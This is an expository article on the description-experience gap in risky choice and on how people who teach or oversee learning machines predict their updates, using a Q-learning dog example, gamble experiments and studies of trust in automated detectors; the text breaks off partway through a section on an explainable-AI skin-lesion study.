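# The description-experience gap in teaching machines, and how people predict a learning machine's updates

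## Description, experience and a machine that learns

The description-experience gap is the finding that people who read an option's odds and payoffs tend to choose differently from people who try the same option repeatedly and see the outcomes. The term comes from psychological research on risky choice, mostly on small gambles for money, which Hertwig and Erev reviewed in *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (2009).

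A similar difference may matter to people who supervise machines that are still learning. They must anticipate how a machine will behave after the next round of feedback, instructions or training, and its present behaviour is only a partial guide. Some supervisors have read how the machine learns, while others have only watched it. The machine itself may be taught through stated rules or through a run of good and bad outcomes. Researchers in psychology, robotics and machine learning have each approached the question of how these differences affect a person's ability to predict what the machine will do next, but rarely together.

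### A dog, a garden and a slider

*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which a person trains a simulated dog in a garden of four tiles in a row, with a door at the right-hand end that represents home. At each step the dog moves one tile left or right, and the person then drags a slider anywhere from -1 (punishment) to 1 (reward). The aim is to teach the dog to head for the door from every tile.

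The dog starts on the tile beside the door. If it goes straight home from there, it never visits the far tiles and learns nothing about them. The person therefore has to drive it away from home first, by punishing steps to the right or rewarding steps to the left, and then undo that lesson once the dog has reached the far end. Each time they use the slider, they have to guess its effect, such as whether a punishment will put the dog off stepping right on that tile only or everywhere, whether one will be enough, and how hard it will be to reverse later.

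The dog is the learner, the machine whose behaviour changes with what people give it. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, which in this garden is four arrows, one per tile. An update is one change in the learner's internal state or parameters, together with the resulting change in behaviour. The person is an overseer, someone responsible for supervising a machine and anticipating its behaviour. Many overseers only watch, but this one is also a teacher because they give the machine feedback.

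A person's mental model of a learner is what they believe about how it works and how it will change. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) describes people drawing on such a model whenever they advise or teach an AI agent, whether by suggesting actions or by demonstrating the task. The model can be badly wrong. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) compared how different machine learning systems progress and found that they take different routes. From this it inferred that teachers who expect a machine to learn as a person does will probably pick the wrong teaching strategy, but it did not test teachers.

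Psychologists distinguish between description and experience, and a mental model can come from either. *Experience and description* (Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga, 2018) defines description as a "full or partial symbolic summary representation of a situation", in words, numbers or images, that someone has provided. Experience is understanding that a person reaches by interacting with the environment. For a person facing a machine, description includes a stated rule, a probability or a reliability figure, and experience is a sequence of outcomes that the person observes or causes. On this account, a mental model becomes a description only when its owner puts it into words for someone else.

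### What one punishment does

The dog learns by Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system uses rewards to improve its behaviour. A Q-learner keeps a table with one number, Q, for each action in each situation. Q is its current estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking that action there. The dog's table has eight entries, one for each of the two directions on each of the four tiles. The dog usually takes the direction with the higher Q, but on one step in ten it picks a direction at random.

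After each step and each piece of feedback, the learner revises the entry for the action it has just taken and leaves the other seven alone:

new Q = (1 − alpha) × old Q + alpha × (reward + gamma × best Q in the next state)

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and a fresh one. The fresh estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action the learner could take next. Alpha, the step size, is the weight on the fresh estimate, so feedback changes nothing when alpha is 0 and the fresh estimate fully replaces the old one when alpha is 1. Gamma, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones, and a learner with gamma at 0 considers only the immediate reward.

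Suppose the dog is one tile further out than its starting place and steps right, onto the tile beside the door. Because of earlier rewards, the best action on that tile has a value of 0.5. The teacher wants the dog to keep walking away from home for now, and punishes the step with -0.3. The old value of stepping right was 0, and alpha is 0.9.

- With gamma = 0, the new value is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−0.3 + 0 × 0.5) = −0.27.
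- With gamma = 0.9, the new value is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.9 × 0.15 = +0.135.

The punished action has gained value for the second dog, whose gamma is 0.9. If stepping left from the same tile still has a value of 0, this dog will repeat the punished step next time, while the dog with gamma at 0 will step left, as the teacher wanted.

The update worked correctly. It subtracted the punishment, but the next tile's value added more than that. Repeating the punishment doesn't help. While the next tile stays worth 0.5, a second punishment of −0.3 raises the value slightly further, to 0.1485, and more of them bring it closer to 0.15. The teacher would have to punish by more than 0.45 to push the value below zero. Changing the step size wouldn't help either. With alpha at 0.1, the value still rises, but to 0.015 instead of 0.135.

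### The overseer who has read the rule and the overseer who has watched

An overseer who knows the update rule, alpha, gamma and the current table can do this sum before touching the slider, but needs all four. Chuang and colleagues distinguish a white-box teacher, who knows the environment and the learner's parameters, from a black-box teacher, who does not know the precise update rule. Both teachers can see the table of Q values. A display of what is "inside" the machine can therefore show the learner's current state without showing how that state will change.

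An overseer who has only watched the dog is in a harder position. The dog stepped right, was punished, and later stepped right again. The punishment may have been too small, the dog may learn slowly, or the second step may have been one of its random moves. The appeal of the next tile may also have outweighed the punishment, but that explanation occurs most readily to someone who already knows about gamma.

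Watching for longer does not necessarily settle the question, and early observations can mislead. Every value in the table starts at 0, so on the first lesson gamma multiplies a next-state value of zero, and a punishment of −0.3 takes both dogs to exactly −0.27. The dogs respond differently only once some neighbouring tile has acquired a positive value. An overseer who spent the opening minutes confirming that punishment puts this dog off an action would have good evidence for that belief, but the belief would later fail, and nothing in the dog's earlier behaviour would have shown this. What observers take as a sign of learning also matters. *Grounding Insight* (2026) examined an existing set of observers' statements about learning agents and concluded that people seem to equate visible success at the task with learning.

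Description is not always better than experience, because a true description can leave out what a teacher needs. "The dog learns from reward and punishment" is true of both dogs, but a teacher who has read only that sentence is no better prepared for the +0.135 than one who has read nothing. Hertwig and colleagues point out that every description has an author, who decides what to include. People readily trust their own experience, but its meaning can be unclear when the sample is small or the causes are tangled, and both are true in the garden. Even a full description helps only a teacher who uses it, and whether people teach better when they can see the effects of their feedback is a question for experiments with human teachers.

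### Why a teacher needs the learner's rule

The garden is one instance of a general problem. Machine teaching, in its mathematical sense, is the choice of feedback or examples so that a given learner reaches a target behaviour. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write it as two nested problems. The learner turns whatever teaching set it receives into a model, by its own fixed procedure. The teacher searches for the teaching set that makes the following sum as small as possible:

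teaching risk (how far the resulting model falls short of the target) + eta × teaching cost (for instance, the number of examples)

Eta sets how much weight the teacher gives to the cost. The teacher already knows the target, and the difficulty is conveying it through the only channel the learner has.

A knowledgeable teacher can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a learner must find the point between 0 and 1 at which a label flips from negative to positive. With randomly drawn examples, it needs about 1,000 to come within 0.001 of that point. If it can choose which points to have labeled, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about ten. A teacher who knows where the label flips needs to give only two examples, one just below that point and one just above.

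The saving depends on the teacher being right about the learner, as another example from Zhu and colleagues shows. The task is to teach a straight line through the origin with a slope of 2 (the numbers here are chosen for convenience). The obvious lesson is a single point on the line, x = 1 and y = 2. A learner that uses ordinary least squares, the textbook method of fitting a line, recovers the slope of 2 from that point. A learner that uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty for steep slopes, shrinks its estimate towards zero, and with a penalty weight of 1 it settles on a slope of 1. To teach this learner a slope of 2, the teacher must show it x = 1 and y = 4, a point that is not on the line. As with the punished dog, the plain meaning of the signal is a poor guide to the update it produces.

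The overview classifies learners by how much the teacher knows about them. The teacher knows a clearbox learner's algorithm completely, but assumes nothing about a blackbox learner and sees only how well each lesson turned out. A graybox learner falls in between. The teacher might know, for example, that it uses ridge regression but not the weight of the penalty. No finite set of examples is then guaranteed to teach the slope exactly. But the teacher can give a few examples, ask the learner for a prediction on a new item, and use the answer to revise the guess about the penalty. This uses experience to fill in what a description of the machine left out, and it is probably the most realistic picture of a competent overseer.

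Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Teaching*, use "machine teaching" in another sense, for a discipline that aims to make human teachers more productive at building models. They want teachers not to have to deal with the learning algorithm, so that people who know their subject but not machine learning can teach, much as a programmer can write code without understanding the compiler. They accept some loss of performance in exchange. One condition of the proposal is that the learner's error falls as the teacher adds labelled examples. The teacher of the dog with gamma at 0.9 has no comparable assurance, since repeating the same punishment did not change what the dog learned. Not knowing the update rule matters little with some learners and a great deal with others, and a teacher who does not know the rule may not be able to tell which kind they are teaching.

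### Where the difference enters

The contrast between description and experience applies both to how a person learns about the machine and to how the person teaches it. The two can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | The person teaches by stating a rule | The person teaches through outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **The person knows the machine from description** | An office manager reads the supplier's account of how a chatbot handles standing instructions, then writes one. | A trainer reads the dog's update rule, including alpha and gamma, then rewards and punishes its steps. |
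| **The person knows the machine from experience** | The manager reads nothing, tries out instructions, and works out from the replies which ones take effect. | The trainer rewards and punishes the dog knowing only how it has moved so far. |

Not every machine can be taught through both description and experience. Zhu and colleagues note that the signals a teacher can use depend on what the learner can accept. The dog's algorithm accepts only a number after each step, so nobody can tell it in a sentence to go home from every tile. A language model, a system trained to produce text, can be taught both ways. Its users can write a rule into the prompt, and its developers can train it further on examples or rewards.

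The boundaries between the cells are also not sharp. Hertwig and colleagues regard description and experience as a continuum, and reading a description can itself be an experience. A written log of a machine's past training runs is a description, but it consists of outcomes. Similarly, worked examples pasted into a prompt are text, but they give instances rather than a rule. Experience also varies in how much control the learner has. People tend to learn more when they control the flow of events than when they watch passively, so a teacher who tests how the dog responds and an overseer who watches a recording of the same session may form different mental models.

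Applying the term to any of these cases extends it. In the gambling studies, the odds stay fixed, both groups face the same options, and the researchers record choices. The usual finding from those studies is that people give rare events too little weight when choosing from experience and too much when choosing from description. Other studies have already applied the idea outside that setting. Chen and colleagues (2016) asked whether the gap appears in people's trust in an automated system with fixed reliability. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) looked for a counterpart in language models' own choices between gambles, where nobody is predicting what the machine will do.

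A machine that learns differs from the gambles used to study the original description-experience gap because its behaviour changes, partly in response to what the overseer does. An overseer who reads the machine's update equation also has different information from one who watches it for an afternoon, so a difference between their predictions might reflect what they know rather than how they learned it. The task is also to predict rather than to choose, and a person can do one well and the other badly. Finally, people who learn from experience generally assume that the future will resemble the past. This is reasonable for a gamble with fixed odds, but successful teaching changes how a learner behaves, so the assumption fails.

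## Why people act differently on described and experienced risks

Parents who look up a vaccine may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. Their doctor knows the same figure, but has also vaccinated many children and has probably never seen a seizure follow. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) use this case in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* to suggest that people who know the same statistics can still disagree, because they weigh a rare event differently depending on whether they have only read about it or also seen for themselves how often it happens.

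Parents and doctors differ in many other ways, which is why psychologists study the question with gambles instead.

### Two buttons on a screen

People might be offered a choice between 3 for certain and an 80% chance of winning 4, with nothing otherwise. In the description condition, they read these odds and payoffs and choose. In the experience condition, they see two buttons and no odds. Each press draws an outcome from that button's option, so one button always shows 3, while the other shows 4 on about four presses in five and 0 on the rest.

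Researchers use three versions of the experience condition, which Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) set out in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*:

- **Sampling.** People press either button as often as they like, at no cost, and then make one choice that counts.
- **Partial feedback.** Every press pays out, and people see only the outcome of the button they pressed. Testing the other button may cost them money, but if they never test it they may never learn that it is better.
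- **Full feedback.** Every press pays out, and people also see what the other button would have paid, so they can learn about both without giving anything up.

Sampling resembles trying out a machine before anything depends on it, while partial feedback is closer to learning about a machine already in use, when the result of each test matters.

### The first results

In *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions* (2003), Barron and Erev had people choose between buttons hundreds of times with feedback. For the gamble above, they took the 80% chance of 4 in 63% of their choices. In a 1979 study, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the same options to people, and only 20% took the risk.

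The other gambles in the 2003 study show that experience did not simply make people take more risks. 72% preferred a certain 3 to a 10% chance of 32. When the same amounts were losses, 60% preferred a 10% chance of losing 32 to a certain loss of 3 (Blavatskyy, 2003, *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*). In both cases, most people chose the option that turns out better when the rare outcome doesn't occur.

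Kahneman and Tversky's participants chose once, while Barron and Erev's chose repeatedly, so the difference between their figures might come from repetition. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues removed the repetition by using the sampling set-up, in which people explore freely but make only one real choice. They gave six problems to 100 students in Haifa. Half of the students read the odds and half sampled, and 25 students in each condition answered each problem.

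| Option with the higher average payoff | Other option | Chose the higher-average option after reading | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
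| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in every problem except the choice between a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3. The percentages after sampling correlated strongly (0.93) with those Barron and Erev had found with repeated choices, so repetition does not seem to cause the pattern.

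In each problem, the people who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less. Discounting the 20% chance of getting nothing makes an 80% chance of 4 attractive, while discounting the 10% chance of winning 32 makes that gamble look poor.

The people who read the odds tended to make the opposite choice, as prospect theory predicts. In this theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of by its probability. For small probabilities, the weight is larger than the probability. This helps explain why the same person might buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy, since both pay out when something unlikely happens.

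In this literature, "underweighting" a rare outcome means choosing as if it were less likely than it is. Participants in the 2004 experiment didn't have to estimate how likely the rare outcome was. Someone might choose as if a 10% event had a 4% chance because they believe the chance is 4%, because they have never seen the event, or because they followed a rule that doesn't involve probabilities.

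Blavatskyy proposes a rule of that kind. A person imagines drawing from both options at once and takes the one more likely to pay more. An 80% chance of 4 beats a certain 3 four times in five, so the person takes the gamble. A 10% chance of 32 beats a certain 3 only one time in ten, so the person takes the 3. A 25% chance of 3 and a 20% chance of 4 each beat the other 20% of the time, and Barron and Erev's participants split 49% to 51% between them. But the rule ignores how much more one option pays than the other, so a person following it would also turn down a 10% chance of 10,000 in favour of a certain 3. It is therefore plausible only for choices between options of similar average value, like those in these experiments.

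### Events that never turn up

The simplest cause of the gap is that people who sample often don't see the rare event. If an event has probability p on each draw, one draw misses it with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so the chance of missing it on all of n draws is:

chance of never seeing the event = (1 − p)^n

If an event has a 5% chance of occurring on each draw, about 36% (0.95^20) of people who draw 20 times will never see it and so will have no evidence that it exists. It takes 59 draws to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, or 299 draws for a 1% event.

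People usually draw far less than that. In the 2004 experiment, the median was 15 draws per problem across both buttons. When one button had a 10% chance of paying 32, the median person drew from it seven times, and 18 of the 25 people (72%) never saw a 32. The formula gives a 48% chance of missing it in exactly seven draws. Some of the difference may be luck, because the group was so small, and people also varied in how often they drew.

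Small samples also mislead people who do see the event. Suppose 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% event, which should turn up twice on average. Hertwig and colleagues calculate that 285 people will see it exactly twice, 323 will see it more often, and 392 will see it once or not at all. More people see the event too rarely than too often, but the average is still two because a few people see it many times. Across the six problems, 78% of the samplers saw the rare event less often than its probability implied.

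The samplers' choices were consistent with the outcomes they had seen. When the rare outcome was good, 23% of people who had seen it less often than expected chose the option containing it, compared with 58% of those who had seen it at least as often as expected. When the rare outcome was bad, 92% of the first group chose that option, compared with 50% of the second. Some of these comparisons rest on a handful of people, and the groups were not random because the samplers chose when to stop. But both differences are in the direction we would expect if missing rare outcomes affected people's choices.

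People may stop so early partly because a small sample makes the decision feel easier. In the data that Wulff and colleagues pooled from many experiments, the average payoffs people saw from the two buttons typically differed by about 40%, while the true averages differed by about 19%. Chance variation in the short samples had roughly doubled the apparent advantage of one option. Someone who sees a large difference has little reason to continue, even if more draws would have reduced it.

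The same arithmetic applies to an overseer who watches 20 runs of a machine. If the machine fails on 5% of runs, more than a third of such overseers will see no failures. The formula also assumes that p stays fixed, but p may change while a machine is learning.

### Recency and memory

People may also give more weight to the outcomes they saw last. When Hertwig and colleagues split each person's draws into two halves, the first half predicted 59% of final choices and the second half predicted 75%. Favoring recent outcomes would add to the underweighting of rare events, because rare events are unlikely to be among the last few outcomes.

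One explanation is that people keep a running value for each button and adjust it after every draw, as the dog does with its table. If the step size alpha stays constant, an outcome from k draws ago has this weight in the current value:

weight = alpha × (1 − alpha)^k

With alpha at 0.2, the latest outcome has a weight of 0.2 and an outcome from ten draws earlier about 0.02. A person who learns this way favours recent outcomes even with a perfect memory, because they never recall the individual draws. A second explanation is that people do try to recall the draws but remember the older ones less well.

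Neither a constant step size nor fading memory fits the pooled data well. Of 21 earlier studies that Wulff and colleagues counted, ten found a recency effect, nine found none, and two found that early outcomes mattered more. Their reanalysis suggests that the effect depends on who sets the number of draws. Later draws predicted people's choices better than earlier ones, by about 4 to 8 percentage points depending on the measure, when people decided for themselves when to stop, but the difference vanished when the experimenter fixed the number. A constant step size should produce recency in both cases, and fading memory should produce more of it when the experimenter sets the number, since those samples tended to be longer.

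Recency may therefore come from how people decide to stop. Imagine someone who draws eight zeros, then a 32, and stops because the 32 has convinced them which option to choose. The last draw predicts their choice because it led them to stop, even though they may remember the zeros perfectly well. Alternatively, people who must decide after every draw whether to continue may also re-evaluate the options each time, which would encourage them to keep a running value for each option. Wulff and colleagues find neither account fully satisfying.

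The evidence on memory capacity is also unclear. Hertwig and colleagues noticed that people drew about seven times from each button, a number that psychologists often associate with the limit of short-term memory. One later study found that people with a longer memory span drew more, but other studies found almost no relationship. People also seem to know reasonably well how often they saw each outcome, at least when researchers average their estimates.

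Favouring recent outcomes is a mistake when the odds are fixed, because an old outcome is as informative as a new one. It makes more sense when the odds change, as they do with a machine that learns. An overseer who brings this habit from fixed systems to a learning machine may be right to do so, but could also overreact to the machine's latest action.

### What is left when the samples are fair

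If the gap arose only because people had seen unrepresentative samples, giving everyone more draws would close it. Much of the research since 2004 has tested this.

Wulff and colleagues assembled 80 data sets from the sampling set-up, in which 4,400 people made 45,239 choices from experience. The data also included 31,353 choices from description. When one group sampled freely and a comparable group read the odds, their choices differed by 9.7 percentage points on average, in the direction of the sampling group underweighting rare events. A second measure, which counted how many choices prospect theory predicts correctly, gave a gap of 13.4 points. Both gaps are well below the 36 points found in the 2004 experiment.

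The average combines types of problem with very different gaps. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reports a gap of 18.7 points when one option is certain and 7 points when both are risky. With partial feedback, the gaps are similar, at 22.7 and 7.9 points. In choices between a risky and a certain option, the gap also grows as the rare event becomes rarer. The famous example of 3 for certain against an 80% chance of 4 is therefore the type of problem where the gap is largest.

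To find out how much of the gap sampling error explains, researchers have tried to give both groups the same information. Some required people to draw 100 times. Others drew outcomes without replacement from a fixed set, so that the final frequencies had to match the stated odds. Others used yoking, which gives each reader a description of what one particular sampler saw. Across the studies that Wulff and colleagues list, the remaining gap averaged 14.8 points and ranged from 3.5 to 26.1.

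Some of these methods create new problems. If a sampler never saw the 32, the yoked reader has to choose between a certain 0 and a certain 3. Everyone takes the 3, so the two groups agree for a reason unrelated to how people treat rare events. People forced to draw 100 times can't choose when to stop, which seems to affect how they use what they see.

Wulff and colleagues avoided both problems by searching the pooled data for cases in which people's own draws happened to come close to the true odds. They found 3,681 such choices, and the gap remained. Six individual choice problems had enough of these choices to analyse, and five showed a gap in the usual direction. Wulff and colleagues conclude that sampling error is the largest cause of the gap but not the only one.

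### The dispute over the remainder

The disagreement over what this remainder means goes back to the first experiments. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes the two sides. The 2003 and 2004 studies argued that choices from experience need a different theory from prospect theory. Fox and Hadar replied in 2006 that sampling error could account for the discrepancy, because small samples usually contain too few rare events. On that view, people who sample may weigh probabilities the same way as people who read a description, but they start from the wrong probabilities.

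Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, point out that the standard comparison changes what people know as well as how they learn it, even when the sampled frequencies match the stated odds. A reader has a complete list of possible outcomes and their exact odds. A sampler who has drawn 4 eighty times and 0 twenty times has seen the right proportions, but cannot rule out an outcome that has not yet appeared. Choosing differently from the reader might be a sensible response to that uncertainty.

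Attempts to measure decision weights directly have not resolved the matter either. Wulff and colleagues reviewed analyses that estimated how much weight people give to the frequencies they experienced. Twelve found that people underweighted rare events, 14 found that they overweighted them, and the rest were in between or inconclusive. The studies used different versions of the task and different estimation methods, which may explain some of the disagreement.

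A person can overweight a rare event in this sense and still make choices that appear to underweight it. Suppose an event has a true probability of 10%, but a person has seen it on only 5% of draws and treats it as if it had an 8% chance. A researcher who compared the person's choice with the 5% they saw could report overweighting, while one who compared the same choice with the true 10% could report underweighting.

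Another possible cause is that people represent described and experienced probabilities in different formats. Nie, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience*. They fixed the draws so that a 20% outcome appeared exactly twice in ten, then asked people to estimate its likelihood both as a percentage and as a frequency. People who had sampled were more accurate with frequencies. Those who had read the odds were almost perfect in both formats for small probabilities and more accurate with percentages for larger ones. The researchers regard the difference in format as one contributor to the gap. But the experiments measured how accurately people estimated likelihoods, and thinking in frequencies may not change what people choose.

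Why people act differently on described and experienced risks is still an open question, as Paul, Pedersen and Fuławka (2025) say in *Decomposing Intolerance of Uncertainty* after reviewing the same evidence. Their own experiment extends the finding beyond choices about money. They asked 100 people to choose between imaginary painkillers with different side effects, and estimated how each person weighted the probabilities. The weights differed between the choices where people had read the risks and those where they had sampled them.

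### A pattern that went the other way

In almost all of this work, people choose between two described options or between two experienced ones. In *Outcome uncertainty influences probability perception and risk attitudes* (Elston, Mackenzie and Mittelstädt, 2021), people chose between a described option and an experienced one with the same odds. If people overweight rare events that are described and underweight those they experience, people trying to win points should prefer the described option when the chance of winning is 20% and the experienced one when it is 80%. People trying to avoid losing points should do the reverse.

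Neither prediction held in two experiments with 60 people each. People trying to win preferred the experienced option at 20%, 50% and 80%, while people trying to avoid losses preferred the described option at all three levels. The preference was strongest at 50%, where neither outcome is rare. An earlier experiment by Ludvig and Spetch had found the same pattern of preferences at 50%. Elston and colleagues suggest that people saw the experienced options as more uncertain, and that this uncertainty attracted them when they could win and put them off when they could lose.

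This result challenges the original finding less than it first appears to, because the "described" options mixed description with experience. Each was a bar whose filled portion represented the probability, but the experimenters did not tell participants what the bars meant. Participants had to work it out from feedback during training, and they continued to receive feedback afterwards. The experiments do show that how people learn about an option can affect their choices even when no rare event is involved, so missed events alone cannot explain every case.

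### Having the odds and the outcomes

Outside the laboratory, people often have both a description of a risk and their own experience of it. A doctor can read the statistics for a treatment and also remember patients who received it. Researchers study this combination by stating the odds and then showing the outcome of each choice.

Theories of choice do not clearly predict what people will do when they have both read the odds and watched the outcomes. Garcia, Cerrotti and Palminteri (2021), in *The description–experience gap*, note that the standard models have little in common. Models of choice from description start with stated probabilities and distort them, while models of choice from experience usually store no probabilities, only a running value that goes up or down with each outcome. A person with both kinds of information has to combine them or ignore one.

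Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011), in *Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description*, found that people largely ignored a description of the odds once they began to see outcomes. People who had both the description and feedback behaved like people who had only feedback, even though the description was accurate and more complete than anything they could have learned from a limited run of trials.

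One reason may be that an accurate description becomes redundant as the outcomes gradually reveal the same information. It is then hard to tell whether people are ignoring the description or no longer need it. Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience*, separated these possibilities by giving people descriptions that disagreed with the outcomes. The descriptions affected people's choices, though less than experience did. This suggests that people still take some account of a description after feedback begins, and that an experiment in which the two sources agree may not detect this influence.

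The effect of a warning also depends on whether it comes before or after experience. In *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) studied people who repeatedly faced an option with a small chance of a bad outcome. Some received a warning at the start, and others received it after a period of safe experience. The later warning had less effect, even though both groups then had the same information about the risk. People seemed to keep giving weight to their run of good luck, although a warning that states the true odds should make that run irrelevant.

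Something similar may happen across a whole country. Hertwig and Wulff report that North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, and that many South Koreans came to treat news of another one calmly. They suggest that decades of uneventful tests are a key reason. This is only an illustration, since South Koreans may also have good political reasons to think that any given test is not an attack. But as with the late warning, people hear an alarming description after long experience of nothing happening.

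### When an instruction changes what people learn

Description can also prevail over experience, although the findings so far have tended to show the reverse. In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning* (Doll, Jacobs and colleagues, 2009), participants repeatedly chose between symbols with different chances of reward and learned from the results. Before they started, the researchers falsely told them that a particular symbol was the most likely to be rewarded, or the least likely. Participants kept following the instruction even as the outcomes contradicted it.

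Doll and colleagues compared two explanations by fitting mathematical models to people's choices. In the first, people learn the correct values from the outcomes, but the instruction overrides those values when they choose. In the second, the instruction changes the learning itself. People give more weight to outcomes that agree with what they were told and less to those that disagree, which is a confirmation bias. The second explanation fitted the choices better.

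The model is a variation on the dog's learning rule with gamma at 0. It adds a bias, b, which is at least 1 and applies only to the symbol that people were told was good. Counting a win as 1 and a failure to win as 0, it can be written as:

after a win: new Q = old Q + b × alpha_win × (1 − old Q)

after a failure to win: new Q = old Q + (alpha_loss / b) × (0 − old Q)

Alpha_win and alpha_loss are the ordinary step sizes for good and bad results. When b is 1, the instruction has no effect. When b is 2, each good result moves the estimate twice as far as it otherwise would, and each bad result moves it half as far.

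An example with convenient numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the symbol pays off 40% of the time and the two step sizes are equal and small. An unbiased learner's estimate will settle around 0.4. For a learner with b at 2, the estimate settles where the upward and downward pushes balance on average:

0.4 × 2 × (1 − Q) = 0.6 × 0.5 × Q

The solution is Q = 0.73. This person will value the symbol more highly than one that pays off 60% of the time. More practice won't correct the mistake, because the same bias affects how the person learns from every new outcome.

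The two explanations also differ in what it would take to correct a false instruction. If the instruction only overrides correct values, a person who learns that it was false can fall back on what they learned from the outcomes. If it has distorted the values, they would still be distorted after the instruction was withdrawn, and the person would need new, unbiased experience to correct them. An overseer who reads an inaccurate account of a machine and then spends weeks watching it might have distorted values but believe that their view came from experience.

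### Which source wins

None of these experiments alone explains why description affected Lejarraga and Gonzalez's participants so little and Doll's so much, but the differences between the experiments suggest some likely reasons.

When people have both a description of a risk and experience of it, the description's influence depends partly on whether it adds anything to what they see. If the stated odds match the outcomes, people have no reason to choose differently, but if the two conflict, people must either change their choices or treat the description as wrong. The influence also depends on how clearly the outcomes can contradict the description. A symbol that pays off 40% of the time still produces plenty of wins, so someone who expects it to be good can take each win as confirmation and each failure as bad luck. If it never paid off, people would probably soon stop believing the instruction.

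The content of the description may matter too. People who are told "this symbol is the best" learn what to choose and how to interpret the results, while people who are told "80% chance of 4" have to decide what to do with the number. An instruction can also limit the evidence people gather. With partial feedback, someone who believes an option is bad will rarely choose it, so they will rarely see it succeed. With full feedback, they would see its successes anyway, although they might still discount them.

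People appear to give more weight to whichever comes first, the description or the experience. The late warning came after people had a history of safe outcomes, while the false instruction came before they had seen any outcomes. This suggests that an early description can shape how people interpret their experience, whereas people weigh a late one against conclusions they have already drawn. However, the experiments used different tasks, and a proper test would give people the same false description before or after the same outcomes.

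## What people conclude about a machine from stated reliability and from use

People can learn a machine's reliability, like the odds of a gamble, either by reading it or through use. Chen, Mishler and colleagues tested whether the difference matters in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (2018). Participants had to spot phishing emails, which pose as trustworthy messages to obtain sensitive information. An automated detector that was sometimes wrong advised them. In two experiments, the researchers varied the detector's reliability, whether they stated it, whether participants received feedback, and how hard the emails were to judge.

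The experiments measured calibration, which is how closely a person's trust in a machine matches its actual performance. Researchers can measure trust subjectively, by asking people, or objectively, by observing behavior such as how often they accept the machine's advice. Feedback improved calibration on both types of measure. Stating the reliability only raised the trust people reported.

Calibrating trust can mean lowering it. Someone who expects a detector to be right 90% of the time should trust it less after learning that it is right only 60% of the time.

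### Eight mistakes or two

A follow-up experiment recruited 510 people online and gave each of them 20 emails to classify. The detector was right about either 60% or 90% of the emails, so it made either eight mistakes or two. For some participants, every mistake was a false alarm, where the detector labelled a genuine email as phishing. For others, every mistake was a miss, where it passed a phishing email as genuine. Some participants read the exact percentage, and some received feedback straight after each decision. *Automation Error Type and Methods of Communicating Automation Reliability Affect Trust* (Chen, Mishler and Hu, 2021) also examines the distinction between false alarms and misses.

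Participants classified more emails correctly when the detector was more reliable and when they received feedback. Telling them the detector's reliability did not improve their accuracy by itself, though it may have helped in combination with other conditions. They agreed less often with a detector that raised false alarms, and too often with a 60% reliable detector that missed phishing emails. Feedback reduced this over-reliance. The type of mistake probably mattered because a false alarm draws attention to an email that the user can then check, while a missed phishing email looks like any other message the detector has passed.

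These results don't fit well with the usual explanation of the description-experience gap, which is that people who sample often never see the rare event. Eight mistakes in 20 are not rare, and even with the 90% detector, anyone who received feedback on all 20 emails would have seen both mistakes. Chen and colleagues likewise describe the 2018 experiments as extending the gap from rare events to common ones.

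A better explanation may be that a reliability figure is hard to act on. Imagine someone who can't tell the emails apart at all and knows that the detector is right 60% of the time. If they always agree with it, they will be right 60% of the time. If they match their agreement to its reliability, by accepting a random 60% of its labels and rejecting the rest, they will be right less often:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

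To do better than 60%, people need to know which labels to reject, and they can't learn that from the percentage. They might learn it from feedback, which shows how often the detector errs, which emails it mislabeled, and what phishing looks like. Some of the improvement may therefore come from people getting better at spotting phishing, without changing their beliefs about the detector. Hadar and Fox similarly objected that in the experiments with gambles, people who read the odds and people who sampled had different information.

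### Fifteen skin lesions and no diagnosis

People can also use a machine for some time without finding out when it is wrong. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK evaluated an AI system's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions. Explainable AI (XAI) shows users something about how it reached a result. For each image, participants saw a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how closely the image resembled the system's training data, and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction. They then rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy. The researchers knew the true diagnoses but did not show them to participants.

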